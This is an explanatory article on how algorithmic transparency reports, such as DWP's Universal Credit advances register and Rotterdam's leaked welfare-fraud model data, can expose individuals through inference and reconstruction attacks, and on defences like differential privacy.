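# Algorithmic Transparency Reports and the Privacy Risk of Revealing How a Classifier Decides

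## What transparency reports contain and how they can expose people

Algorithmic transparency is the practice of disclosing how automated systems reach decisions about people, so that those people and the systems' overseers can check and challenge the decisions. The idea goes back to the 1970s, when lenders began to score consumers by computer. A transparency report is any information an organisation releases for this purpose, whether to one person, an overseer or the public. It may be a paragraph on a government website or a complete copy of the system. Because organisations build these systems from records about people and apply them to people, an outsider who studies a report can sometimes infer facts about individuals.

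### Classifiers and the case for disclosure

Most of these systems are classifiers, which assign people or things to categories, such as "approve" or "refuse", from data about them. To build one, an organisation gathers past cases with known outcomes, called training data, and runs a program that adjusts a formula until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. The finished formula, called the decision rule, turns a new person's data into a probability of each decision. The organisation then picks a cut-off probability and treats people above it differently from people below it.

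Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a classifier on requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants waiting for their first regular benefit payment. In its public register entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP says it trained the classifier on the outcomes of earlier requests. The classifier estimates the probability that each new request is fraudulent, and a member of staff reviews high-risk requests before any money is paid. In the financial year 2024 to 2025, DWP provided 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, and it estimates that fraud and error on them cost between £0 and £60 million.

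A claimant whom an algorithm singles out usually knows nothing about its formula, and a fault in the formula is repeated across thousands of cases. In 2020 an algorithm that estimated grades for British pupils who could not sit their exams because of the pandemic favoured pupils at private schools. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme generated false debts for people on benefits. *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, cites both episodes in explaining why Britain needed a disclosure standard, and argues that a lack of transparency made many such controversies worse.

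Few people object to disclosure in principle. In *State of the Evidence*, Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido (2023) cite a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI in which transparency was the most common principle. They found far less agreement about what an organisation should release.

### From register entry to released model

The least detailed kind of report is a plain-language entry in a public register. The UK government published a template for such entries, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), in November 2021. Its guidance for public bodies, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), divides an entry into two tiers. Tier 1 tells the general public what the tool does and why, in a couple of sentences per question. Tier 2 is for journalists, campaign groups and other public bodies, and covers who is responsible for the tool, how it fits into the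 decision, the models and data behind it, and the risks the department has considered.

In February 2024 the government made entries compulsory for central departments. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), a department must publish one for any tool, in pilot or full use, that significantly influences a decision affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. The duty also applies to agencies and similar bodies that serve the public. It is set by policy, not legislation, and according to a government statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*, officials enforce it through spending controls when a team asks for a budget. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* records just over 70 entries in the register in May 2025, when the Service launched a new version of the template,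 and by the end of that year departments had covered every relevant tool they had identified up to March. The OECD post puts the total at 125 in 2026.

In DWP's entry for the advances classifier, seventeen fields contain only a note that DWP has withheld the answer under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement. These fields include the classifier's architecture, the data behind it and the scale on which DWP uses it. The rest of the entry describes a procedure and its safeguards, and nobody could learn anything about a particular claimant from it. Under the exemptions policy, departments need not consider personal data when deciding what to remove from any entry, because entries hold information about tools and not about people. That seems right for a register entry, but it becomes doubtful as the detail increases.

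More detailed reports give figures about the classifier as a whole. Influence figures state how much one input, such as age or savings, affects decisions across everybody. Fairness figures compare groups. A fairness gap, for example, is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. DWP publishes a related ratio, which divides the share of one group's requests that the classifier marks as high risk by the same share for a comparison group. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment from July 2025, reports that the classifier referred requests from non-UK nationals for review 2.27 times as often as those from UK nationals, but staff refused almost exactly the same share of referrals in both groups. Requests from claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.80 times as likely to be referred as those from claimants aged 35 to 44, but the referrals proved right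 only 0.58 times as often. DWP concluded that the classifier was not working as well as it should for some groups and undertook to retrain it.

Readers can also use such figures to work out information the publisher withheld. The assessment puts the referral rate for claimants aged 66 and over at 49.24 times the rate for 35-to-44-year-olds. No group can have a referral rate above 100%, so the rate for 35-to-44-year-olds cannot exceed 1 divided by 49.24, or about 2%. The rate for those aged 55 to 65 is 2.80 times that of 35-to-44-year-olds, so it must be under 6%. DWP had withheld the scale of the classifier's use, but readers can recover a good part of it from these ratios. A ceiling on a referral rate harms no one, but claimants aged 66 and over made up only 0.1% of the data, and the smaller a group is, the closer such calculations come to describing particular people.

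An explanation of a single decision is more detailed still, and it usually goes to the person the decision is about. It may be a feature-importance explanation, which lists each input's numerical contribution to the decision. For a refused loan, the list might be minus 0.30 for income, minus 0.15 for a missed payment and plus 0.05 for a long time in the same job. It may instead be a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to the person's data that would have changed the decision, such as an income £3,000 higher.

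*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that since 5 February 2026, people in the UK have had a right to information about significant decisions based solely on automated processing, but the right does not apply if a human is meaningfully involved. DWP says that humans make its decisions on advances. These staff see no risk score and do not know that the classifier sent them the case, so they could not explain the classifier's role to a refused claimant.

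In the fullest form of disclosure, an organisation releases the model itself, a simplified copy of it, or the data, and outsiders can run whatever tests they like. Publishing source code may still do little for the public. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, whose work Valderrama and colleagues discuss, hold that people need to know enough to approve or disapprove of a system's performance, and that access to the code does not necessarily give them that knowledge. A release is also permanent, and simplifying the model first does not make it safe. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), which compares 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations, describes one in which a simplified, readable copy revealed more about the training data than the original classifier did.

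Explaining a classifier's decisions can also reveal the model itself, because an outsider who can ask for enough explanations can build a copy. In one experiment that Oksuz and colleagues review, researchers sent 1,000 queries to a classifier that answered with counterfactual explanations. They knew beforehand only how each input was distributed in the population, yet their copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time.

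An organisation can also give an overseer details that it withholds from the public. The IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, reported that DWP had shared classified information about the advances classifier, partly on a site visit, and that this assured the IMA that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Requests from non-UK nationals still drew more than twice the referrals, so other inputs presumably correlate with nationality.

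### Why organisations hold back

Privacy is one of several reasons for secrecy, and often not the main one. Valderrama and colleagues also list trade secrets, intellectual property, state secrets and the fear of gaming. Gaming means changing one's behaviour or answers to get past the classifier, as when a fraudster learns what triggers a warning and avoids it. DWP at first withheld its fairness analysis on this ground too, and Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* criticised the department for announcing a reassuring conclusion without the analysis behind it. On trade secrets, the exemptions policy warns departments that a broad reading of the commercial exemption would undermine the purpose of the register, and that firms selling to government should expect some openness.

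These reasons do not all justify hiding the same things. The architecture of the advances classifier might help a fraudster or a competitor, but on its own it would reveal nothing about a given claimant. Referral rates for small groups are less useful to a fraudster and much closer to personal data. Redacting a report to prevent gaming may therefore do little to protect privacy.

### Whom a report can expose

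Privacy researchers call anyone who tries to learn personal data from a report an adversary, whether a curious neighbour or a criminal. The adversary usually wants to find out a sensitive attribute, meaning a fact about someone, such as income, illness or ethnicity, that the adversary does not know and should not learn.

The people in the training data are the most obvious targets. Many classifiers fit the records they were built on more closely than new ones, a fault called overfitting. Anything an organisation computes from such a classifier, including explanations of its decisions, can then contain traces of particular records. The people in those records may not have dealt with the organisation for years.

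The person whose decision is explained faces a different risk, even if her data was never used in training. Her explanation is calculated from her own details, so an adversary who gets hold of it, because she shared it or someone stole it, may be able to work backwards to those details. Oksuz and colleagues stress that this risk exists even if the classifier retained nothing about her.

Finally, a published rule can expose anyone it applies to. Suppose a town gives free bus passes to residents aged 65 and over. A passenger who knows the rule and sees a neighbour board with a free pass learns something about the neighbour's age, without access to her record or an explanation of her case. The same reasoning works when the rule concerns savings or health and the visible outcome is a refused loan.

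### What an adversary can learn

Membership inference means working out whether a given person's record was in the training data. This can expose people even though the adversary must already have the record. For example, if a debt charity trains a classifier on its clients' files, an employer who establishes that a job applicant's record was among them learns that the applicant once sought help with debt.

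Attribute inference means working out a sensitive attribute of a particular person. For example, a firm might announce that its ten engineers earned £50,000 on average in March, and that the average rose to £51,000 in April after one more joined. If nobody else's pay changed, the newcomer's salary is 11 × £51,000 − 10 × £50,000 = £61,000.

Reconstruction means recovering whole records, or large parts of them, from what an organisation released. For example, a chess club with five members might publish a few summary statistics that look harmless: the youngest member is 24, the median age is 30, the oldest member is 60, the average age is 36, and the two youngest members average 26. The two youngest members' ages add up to 52, so the second youngest is 28. All five ages add up to 180, so the remaining member is 38, and every member's age is now known.

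### Measuring an attack and limiting it

Membership inference is rarely certain, so researchers report how often it succeeds. They test the attack on people who were in the training data (members) and people who were not (non-members). The true-positive rate is the share of members whom the attack labels as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members whom it labels as members. The two rates are equal for an attack that guesses at random.

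Oksuz and colleagues cite a test on home-loan data in which an attacker used counterfactual explanations to identify members, with a true-positive rate of 5.13% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the attack would flag about 51 members and 10 non-members, so about five in six people flagged would be members. If only 100 of 10,000 people were members, it would flag about 5 members and 99 non-members, so nearly everyone flagged would be a non-member. Several other combinations of data and method in the same study gave results close to guessing.

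Average accuracy can hide a serious leak, so Oksuz and colleagues want the true-positive rate reported at a low false-positive rate. An attack that identifies 1% of the training records with near certainty and guesses at random on the rest has an average accuracy barely above 50%, so it would look useless even though it exposed that 1% almost completely.

Differential privacy sets a limit in advance on what any attack of this kind can achieve. It is a guarantee that a release would look nearly the same with any one record changed. To provide it, an organisation adds randomness to the calculation, commonly noise scaled to the most that one record could move the result. Let M be the randomised procedure that produces the release, D the data, D′ the same data with one record changed, and S any set of possible releases. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

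Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and ε (epsilon) is a number that the organisation chooses. At ε = 0.1, replacing one person's record with someone else's can make any given release at most about 1.11 times as likely. At ε = 1 the limit is 2.72 times, and at ε = 5 it is 148 times. Smaller values protect more but require more noise.

To apply the formula to membership inference, let S be the set of releases that would lead the adversary to say "member". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate, so the true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, no attack can have a true-positive rate above 2.7%, so the 5.13% in the home-loan test would be impossible. With ε = 5, the bound is 148%, which doesn't limit the attack because it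 is above 100%.

The guarantee covers only the records in D. If an organisation trains a classifier with differential privacy, any explanation it computes from that classifier alone keeps the guarantee for the people in the training data. The details of the person whose decision is being explained enter the calculation afterwards, and Oksuz and colleagues caution that such training does not automatically protect that person. Nor does it protect people whom a published rule exposes. Even if a town arrived at its bus-pass rule with perfect differential privacy, the neighbour's free pass would reveal just as much.

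Eight cases show such leaks and attempts to prevent them. In Rotterdam, a disclosure about the city's welfare fraud model contained rows of data inside a chart. The next two cases concern published rules that turn a refusal into information about the person refused, and influence reports that researchers protected with noise. Three more concern fairness figures that reveal a person's group, explanations that reveal who was in the training data, and explanations that reveal the person they are written for. The last two concern a European court ruling on a credit score from Dun & Bradstreet, and giving auditors access instead of publishing.

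## Rotterdam's welfare fraud model: rows of data inside a chart

In 2017, the Dutch city of Rotterdam began using a classifier it had developed with the consultancy Accenture to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The classifier calculated a risk score between 0 and 1 for each recipient from 315 inputs, ranging from age, gender and neighbourhood to the length of the person's last romantic relationship and caseworkers' remarks on the person's appearance. Officials ranked recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked in an average year. Some had to produce bank statements, and investigators visited others at home, reportedly going through the laundry and counting toothbrushes.

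The classifier was a gradient boosting machine, a model made of many small decision trees. A decision tree sorts a record using a series of questions, such as "Is this person under 27?" Each answer determines the next question, until the record reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, that holds a number. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees of up to nine questions each, built one after another so that each corrected errors left by the ones before. To score a person, the model added up their 500 numbers and scaled the total. The city trained the model on records of people it had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The "fraud" label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating.

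### What the city released and what it refused

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent two years trying to obtain the code, model file and training data of a system like this one. The newsroom's *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities the reporters contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code.

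The city's first reply contained the source code used to train the model, a list of the inputs with their relative importance, evaluations of the model's performance and a handbook for the city's data scientists. The city released descriptions of the inputs over the next year. In autumn 2022, facing possible court action, it also agreed to hand over the trained model file, which anyone can use to calculate scores. Rotterdam's director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, said the city wanted to be open and to learn from what outsiders found.

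The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead, it sent an HTML file (a web page) with a histogram for each input. These bar charts show how many people have each value, such as how many have lived at their address for a given number of days.

### Rows behind the bars

A browser draws a chart like this from numbers in the page's code. It needs only the height of each bar, but Rotterdam's file also held the individual records used to calculate those heights. The reporters found the records when they looked at the code. Rotterdam confirmed the mistake, said that "this should not have happened", and reported the disclosure to its privacy officer. It later asked the reporters to delete the data.

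Lighthouse does not give the number of rows, but its figures imply about 12,700. People under 27 make up 6.93% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, and Lighthouse calculates that a representative dataset of the same size would contain about 880 of them. The rows had no names, phone numbers or postcodes. They also lacked the fraud labels, which the city withheld on privacy grounds.

The reporters moved the file to a secure location and restricted access. After consulting privacy experts and media freedom lawyers, they decided to use the rows for their analysis and delete them after publication. They relied on the journalism exemptions in European data protection law, which they would not have needed if the rows had been anonymous.

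They also altered the scores they published themselves. To illustrate their findings they used the scores of 1,000 real people from the data, but raised or lowered each score by a tiny amount. Otherwise, someone who had the model and knew enough about a person could calculate that person's exact score and look for it in the list. The change hides people only if it is larger than the typical gap between neighbouring scores. With 1,000 scores between 0 and 1, that gap is 0.001 or less, so a small adjustment may well have been enough.

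### Why removing the names was not enough

An adversary could find someone in the data without a name. Suppose the target is a 25-year-old woman. Only 52 people in the data were under 27. Gender and the city's nine district columns divide them into 18 groups, averaging about three people each. Adding her number of children, or her language, for which the city had 265 codes, would probably leave a single row.

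The same thing can happen to older people. One column counted the days each person had lived at their current address, and a landlord knows when a tenant moved in. If the 12,700 people had moved in at an even rate over ten years, only three or four would share any given number of days. Matching on gender and district as well would usually leave one row. The landlord would need to know roughly when the city compiled the data, but could estimate that from another tenant whose row was easy to find.

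Once he has the row, he can carry out attribute inference by reading everything else in it, including how long the tenant has had money problems and what caseworkers wrote about her. He also learns that the city had investigated her, since the data covered only people it had investigated. Deleting a few more columns would not help much, because with 315 columns almost any handful of known facts will identify someone.

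A row that fits the tenant could still belong to someone else with the same few details, because fewer than half of the city's recipients were in the file. Each further detail that fits makes a false match less likely. The risk is inferred from what the columns held, and no one is known to have exploited it. Lighthouse describes no attempt to put names to the rows.

### What the rows made possible

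The accident also gave the public its best evidence about the model. Todd Feathers of the news site The Markup called the accident a stroke of luck in April 2023. Feathers points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the public had waited six years since the model's introduction for a full account of how it worked.

With the rows and the model file, the reporters could run controlled tests. To measure the effect of gender, for example, they made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and ran both through the model. Any difference in scores came from gender alone. They counted a person as flagged if the score was above the cutoff for the top 10% of scores in the real data.

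In these tests, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch, and women were 1.25 times as likely as men. Age had the largest effect of any input. Changing it alone moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. When the reporters combined several characteristics, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man. The model was not good at finding fraud. In the city's own evaluation, it did 50% better than random selection, and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed its performance curve for Lighthouse, called it "essentially random guessing".

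Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and agreed that the Dutch-language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. It had already suspended the model in 2021, after its own checks found bias it could not remove.

Because the city withheld the labels, the reporters could not check whether groups with higher scores had broken the rules more often, or whether the model wrongly accused some groups more than others. The city's privacy concern was reasonable, since each label records whether a particular person broke the law. But without the labels, outsiders could not answer the question the city would most need answered to defend the model.

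I think the discrimination tests only partly depended on the leak, because a controlled test requires the model and a realistic set of people, who do not have to be real. The reporters used the rows to generate a dataset of invented people, with similar distributions in each column and similar relationships between columns, and released it so that others could repeat the work. The tests gave mostly similar results on this dataset, although the effect of poor Dutch was larger than in the real data. The main discrepancy was in gender. In the simple comparison, which does not hold other characteristics equal, invented men were slightly more likely to be flagged than invented women, the reverse of the real data.

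Rotterdam could therefore have generated synthetic rows itself and withheld the real ones, but outsiders would have had to trust that the synthetic people resembled the real ones. The reporters could check this, and discover the discrepancy over gender, only because they had both sets of rows.

### What the model could give away by itself

Even without the histograms, a model file can expose training data. It can contain whole rows, as the chart did. The gbm package for the programming language R, a common tool for building boosted trees, saves a copy of the training data with the finished model by default. Lighthouse, which ran Rotterdam's model in R, does not report finding any rows in the file. But even a file with no stored rows can reveal something about the training data, as a small invented example shows.

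A town trains a single decision tree on 40 past investigations and publishes it. Many programs print, next to each leaf, how many training records ended up there and with what outcome. The town leaves these counts in:

| Answers leading to the leaf | People | Broke the rules | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 or over, no long-term money problems | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| 27 or over, long-term money problems | 12 | 8 | 4 |
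| Under 27, no addiction treatment | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Under 27, addiction treatment | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A neighbour who knows that the town investigated a particular 24-year-old, and that he is in treatment for addiction, can learn from the last row that he broke the rules. If she knows instead that he had to repay benefits, she can learn about the addiction from the same row. The three other young people are exposed too, since anyone who knows that one of them was cleared can tell that this person was not in treatment. Without the counts, the tree would show only that the town regards young people in treatment as high-risk, and the neighbour could not tell whether that came from one case or fifty.

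Sébastien Gambs and two colleagues showed in 2012 that an adversary can work backwards like this through a whole tree and list the values each training record could have had. *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to rule lists, which are chains of "if this, then that" rules. It also measured how much each model reveals about its training data by comparing, on a logarithmic scale, the number of possible records before and after the adversary sees the model. The town's tree uses three yes/no facts about each person, so there are eight possible records. For the young person in the last leaf, only two remain, because the tree doesn't show whether they have money problems. On the logarithmic scale, uncertainty about this person falls from three units to one, a reduction of two-thirds.

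Ferry and colleagues tested this on American census records and on records of offenders in Florida. The leak varied so much from person to person that an average hides the difference. For a list of up to ten rules built from census records with 24 yes/no columns, the model removed about 5% of the uncertainty for the least exposed people and over 40% for the most exposed. This is because someone caught by the first rule has revealed one answer out of 24, or about 4%, while someone who passes through all ten has revealed ten, or about 42%.

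They also compared models built by a quick, step-by-step method with models that a slower program had proved to be the most accurate for their size. At the same accuracy, the optimal models leaked less information because they contained no unnecessary conditions. An organisation that publishes a readable model therefore has both practical and privacy reasons to keep it short.

These experiments required every leaf or rule to cover at least 1% of the training records, so no leaf contained just one person. The results also describe what the adversary learns about unnamed rows, and linking a row to a name requires outside knowledge, like the landlord's.

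### From one tree to a whole forest

Most models that organisations use contain many trees. A random forest, for example, trains each tree separately, considers only a random selection of columns at each question, and averages the trees' answers. Each tree's counts give more information about the same people, but they do not show which person in one tree is which person in another.

Sometimes an adversary can work that out. Suppose the town publishes a second tree, in which one person under 27 lives alone and broke the rules, while three live with others and were cleared. Only one young person broke the rules in the first tree, so it must be the same person, and the neighbour now knows that he lives alone. With hundreds of questions and many people, the adversary must find a set of records that fits every count in every tree, which is like solving a very large sudoku.

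In *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (2024), Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues gave this puzzle to a general-purpose solver. They used the census data, the Florida data and a set of credit card customers from Taiwan, each with 15 to 22 yes/no columns. For each test, they trained forests of up to 100 trees on 100 randomly chosen people, using scikit-learn, a library that stores the counts automatically. They then matched each reconstructed record to the nearest real one and measured the share of wrong answers.

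When every tree used all 100 people, the solver recovered the data from the deepest forests without error. Forests usually use bagging, which trains each tree on a random draw from the records, so some people appear several times in a tree and others not at all. This makes recovery harder, because a count of three might mean three people or one person drawn three times. The solver still recovered about 90% to 95% of the answers.

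The second figure is less alarming when compared with random guessing, which gets 74% to 79% of the answers right in the same three datasets. Someone who knew what was common in the population would do better than that without seeing the model, so some of the gain over guessing may reflect general patterns rather than facts about individuals. This objection does not apply to the forests without bagging, where the solver recovered every record exactly.

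A large training set does not seem to give much protection either. Without bagging, the solver recovered 1,500 Florida records with no error in about two hours on average, and the time grew somewhat more slowly than the square of the number of records. If that trend continued, 12,700 records would take a little over three days. But the Florida records had only 15 columns, and the software reached a technical limit at 750 records for the census data and 500 for the credit card data.

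Ferry and colleagues' result may not apply to Rotterdam's model, because they did not test boosted trees, whose leaves hold corrections to earlier trees rather than counts of people. *TimberStrike* (2025) describes a reconstruction attack on boosted trees, but in a setting where several organisations train a model together without pooling their records. An attacker there sees different information from what a published model file contains. Whether someone could rebuild Rotterdam's 12,700 rows from its 500 trees is still an open question.

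### Whether noise solves the problem

Differential privacy is the obvious defence. Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues tested it in *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025), a year after the forest attack, on the same three datasets and again with 100 people at a time. They built forests with questions chosen at random, without using the data, and added noise to the counts in the leaves. They then changed the attack so that the solver looked for the records most likely to have produced the noisy counts.

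The attack's accuracy depended heavily on ε. For the Florida data and a forest of ten trees with five levels of questions, random guessing gets 21% of answers wrong. The attack got 7% wrong at ε = 5, 16% at ε = 1 and 29% at ε = 0.1, which is worse than guessing. Across the experiments, the forests that fully resisted the attack generally predicted no better than a rule that gives everyone the same answer, although a few forests with one or thirty trees resisted the attack and predicted better than that rule.

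This is a harsh test of differential privacy because 100 people is very few. The trees must share the total ε, so in a forest of ten trees with ε = 1, each tree gets only 0.1 and the noise moves each count by about ten people on average. When most leaves contain only a few people, that destroys nearly all the information. The size of the noise does not depend on the number of records, so with 12,700 people the counts would be over a hundred times larger and the same noise would reduce accuracy much less. Beating random guessing also does not prove that a particular person has been exposed. But the study shows that an ε that sounds protective does not by itself establish how much an attacker can rebuild.

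Research has since moved towards using such attacks as a check before release. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a July 2026 survey, presents reconstruction from forests as a form of audit, with noisy forests as the next extension. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi, November 2026) proves that, for any training method, a good enough membership test can be turned into a reconstruction attack. In principle, the adversary can try the test on every possible record and keep the ones it accepts.

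The condition is very demanding because the test's false-positive rate must be no more than roughly one divided by the square of the number of training records. Otherwise, false alarms would outnumber the true records. For 12,700 records, the limit is about one in 160 million, far below the home-loan test's rate of one in 100. Levi's proof shows that the two kinds of attack are closely related, but it does not make today's membership attacks practical for rebuilding data.

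### Simplified copies

A city worried about releasing its model might publish a simplified copy instead. It would run the original model on many records and train a single readable decision tree to imitate the results. This copy can reveal more about the training data than the original does.

Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti (2025) measured the difference in *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers*. They trained random forests and neural networks on census, bank and artificial data, used a method called TREPAN to make a simplified decision-tree copy of each, and ran three membership attacks on the originals and the copies. In one setting, the attacker knew only how many columns the training data had. On the census data, the standard attack identified 32% of the neural network's training records when run on the original and 76% when run on the copy. For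 the random forest, the share rose from 36% to 77%. One likely reason is that TREPAN trains the copy on an expanded version of the original training data, so the real records are used in training a second time.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the attack. A newer attack, designed for adversaries with no background knowledge, identified 78% of the forest's training records without the copy and 82% with it. Many of the differences on the bank data were even smaller.

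These percentages are also hard to interpret, because an attack that labels everyone a member identifies 100% of members but gives the attacker no information. The results tables report precision, the share of people labelled as members who really were, but no false-positive rate. On the census data, precision stayed between 70% and 79% in the comparisons where the copy looked much worse. If 78% of the people tested were members, random labelling would also have a precision of 78%. When precision barely changes, the attack on the copy labels more people as members, but each label is about as reliable as before. The copies may well expose more people, but the figures do not establish how sure an adversary could be about any one of them.

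*Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) still lists decision trees that imitate a hidden model among the known targets of membership attacks. Naretto and colleagues also tested small trees that each imitate the model only around one person's case, as an explanation of a single decision does. Attacks on collections of these trees generally did no better than attacks on the original model. They worked poorly when the attacker had only a few explanations, then improved with more and levelled off at about 80 explanations.

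## Publishing the decision rule: what a refusal reveals

Rotterdam's leaks all came from traces of the training data. Even if an organisation removed every trace, its published rule could still expose the people it applies to, as the free bus pass exposed the neighbour's age. *Achieving Transparency Report Privacy in Linear Time* (Chen, Golubchik and Pal, 2021) studies the privacy hazards of reports that cover both how an algorithm decides and whether it is fair. It proposes altering the published figures, within limits, so that the report reveals less about individuals.

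### What a neighbour can work out

This section uses an invented example throughout to show how a refusal can reveal an applicant's income. A lender announces that it approves high earners with probability 0.9 and low earners with probability 0.1. Half of all applicants are low earners. Alice's neighbour hears that the lender refused her. Out of 1,000 applicants, the lender refuses 450 of the 500 low earners and 50 of the 500 high earners, so 90% of those refused are low earners. The neighbour's estimate of the probability that Alice is a low earner therefore rises from 50% to 90%.

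The neighbour can estimate how likely Alice is to have a low income without seeing her file or the model. She needs only the rule, the outcome and a rough idea of how common low incomes are. The lender refuses low earners nine times as often as high earners, so a refusal multiplies the odds of a low income by nine. If 80% of applicants from Alice's street are low earners, the odds go from 4 to 1 up to 36 to 1, and the neighbour is 97% sure that Alice is a low earner. If only 20% are, she is 69% sure.

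A decision can also reveal a fact that the rule does not use. Nationality is not a risk factor in DWP's advances classifier, but anyone who knew that it had referred a particular request could multiply the odds that the claimant was a non-UK national by 2.27, the ratio of the two groups' referral rates. Outsiders are unlikely to be able to make this calculation, because even DWP's reviewing staff cannot tell which requests the classifier picked, but a refused loan is easier for outsiders to learn about.

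### Altering the published figures

Suppose the lender allows each published approval probability to be off by up to 0.1. It keeps its real rule but announces 0.8 for high earners and 0.2 for low earners. A neighbour who believes these figures would calculate that the lender refuses 400 of the 500 low earners and 100 of the 500 high earners, so Alice's refusal would make the neighbour only 80% sure that Alice is a low earner.

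To see why the lender cannot do better within its tolerance, write H and L for the announced approval probabilities of high and low earners, and p for the share of applicants who are low earners. After a refusal, the neighbour's confidence that Alice is a low earner is

p(1 − L) / [p(1 − L) + (1 − p)(1 − H)]

The ratio's numerator and denominator are both linear in H and L, meaning that each announced number is only multiplied by a constant and added. The ratio is not linear, but Chen and colleagues built their scheme on linear fractional programming, a standard technique for minimising such ratios.

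The main trick is to rewrite the limit on the ratio as a condition whose boundary is a straight line. To hold the neighbour's confidence to 80% when p is one half, the lender needs 1 − L ≤ 4(1 − H), which comes from multiplying out the fraction. The tolerance requires L to be at most 0.2 and H to be at least 0.8. The left side is then at least 0.8 and the right side at most 0.8, so only L = 0.2 and H = 0.8 work, and no pair can achieve less than 80%. The best answer lies where the limits meet, so a program need not search every combination. Chen and colleagues describe their scheme as linear-time, meaning that computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

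According to *Special Issue on Data Transparency* (2022), the editorial of the journal issue that carried the paper, an organisation can tune the alteration either by setting how accurate the report must be and getting as much privacy as that allows, or by setting the level of privacy and getting the most accurate report possible at that level.

However, the alteration gives the least protection to people whose incomes were easiest to guess. Under the altered figures, a refusal multiplies the odds of a low income by four instead of nine. This lowers the neighbour's confidence from 69% to 50% on the street where 20% of applicants are low earners, but only from 97% to 94% on the street where 80% are.

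### What happens to the fairness figures

Overseers use the same report to check for discrimination, and Chen and colleagues also analysed how their alterations affect fairness measures. In the loan example, suppose that 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B are high earners. The lender actually approves 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of group A and 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42% of group B, a fairness gap of 0.16. The announced rule gives rates of 56% and 44%, a gap of 0.12. An overseer who relies on the announced rule and opens an inquiry whenever the gap exceeds 0.15 would not investigate this lender.

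Larger tolerances buy more privacy and hide more of the gap:

| Tolerance | Announced approval, high and low earners | Neighbour's confidence after a refusal | Reported fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 90% | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 70% | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 0 |

At a tolerance of 0.4 the neighbour learns nothing, and the report describes a lender that ignores income and treats the two groups identically.

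The error can make the lender look better by shrinking a gap, but it can also reverse one. With a tolerance of 0.1, the alteration lowers group A's reported approval rate by two percentage points and raises group B's by two, whatever the true rates are. If the lender used a separate rule for each group and actually approved 51% of group A and 49% of group B, the report would show 49% for group A and 51% for group B.

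Publishing the true approval rates, 58% and 42%, next to the altered rule would not let the lender avoid all this, because a reader who knows the income mix of each group can solve for the real rule. If H and L are the approval rates for high-income and low-income applicants, the equations are 0.6H + 0.4L = 0.58 and 0.4H + 0.6L = 0.42. Subtracting the second from the first gives H − L = 0.8, and adding them gives H + L = 1, so H is 0.9 and L is 0.1. To keep the protection, the lender has to distort the fairness figures as well. Releasing correct fairness figures repeatedly creates a different problem for overseers, because readers can compare one release with the next.

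### A report that is false by design

This approach misleads everyone who reads the lender's report. Low earners deciding whether to apply would think their chances twice as good as they are. The neighbour would also be only 80% sure that Alice has a low income if she trusts the lender. Among the people the lender refuses, 90% still have low incomes, so anyone who knows the real rule can predict Alice's income as well as before.

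People can discover the real rule by watching decisions. Suppose a consumer forum collects the outcomes of 100 high earners. The real rule would approve about 90 of them, give or take 3, and the announced rule about 80, give or take 4. If the replies are honest, they would usually be enough to show that the announced figure is wrong. A large broker or a comparison website would have far more outcomes to check.

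Readers who know how the lender altered its figures can also undo the alteration. If the lender says it moved each figure by 0.1 in whichever direction protects applicants most, the neighbour can move them back. The second way of tuning the scheme is harder to reverse but still reveals something. A lender that alters its figures only as far as needed to reach 80% will publish figures that give exactly 80%, and a reader who sees that number can guess that the true one was higher. *Transparent Anonymization* (2010) reported the same weakness in most anonymisation methods of the time, which failed against adversaries who knew the method in full.

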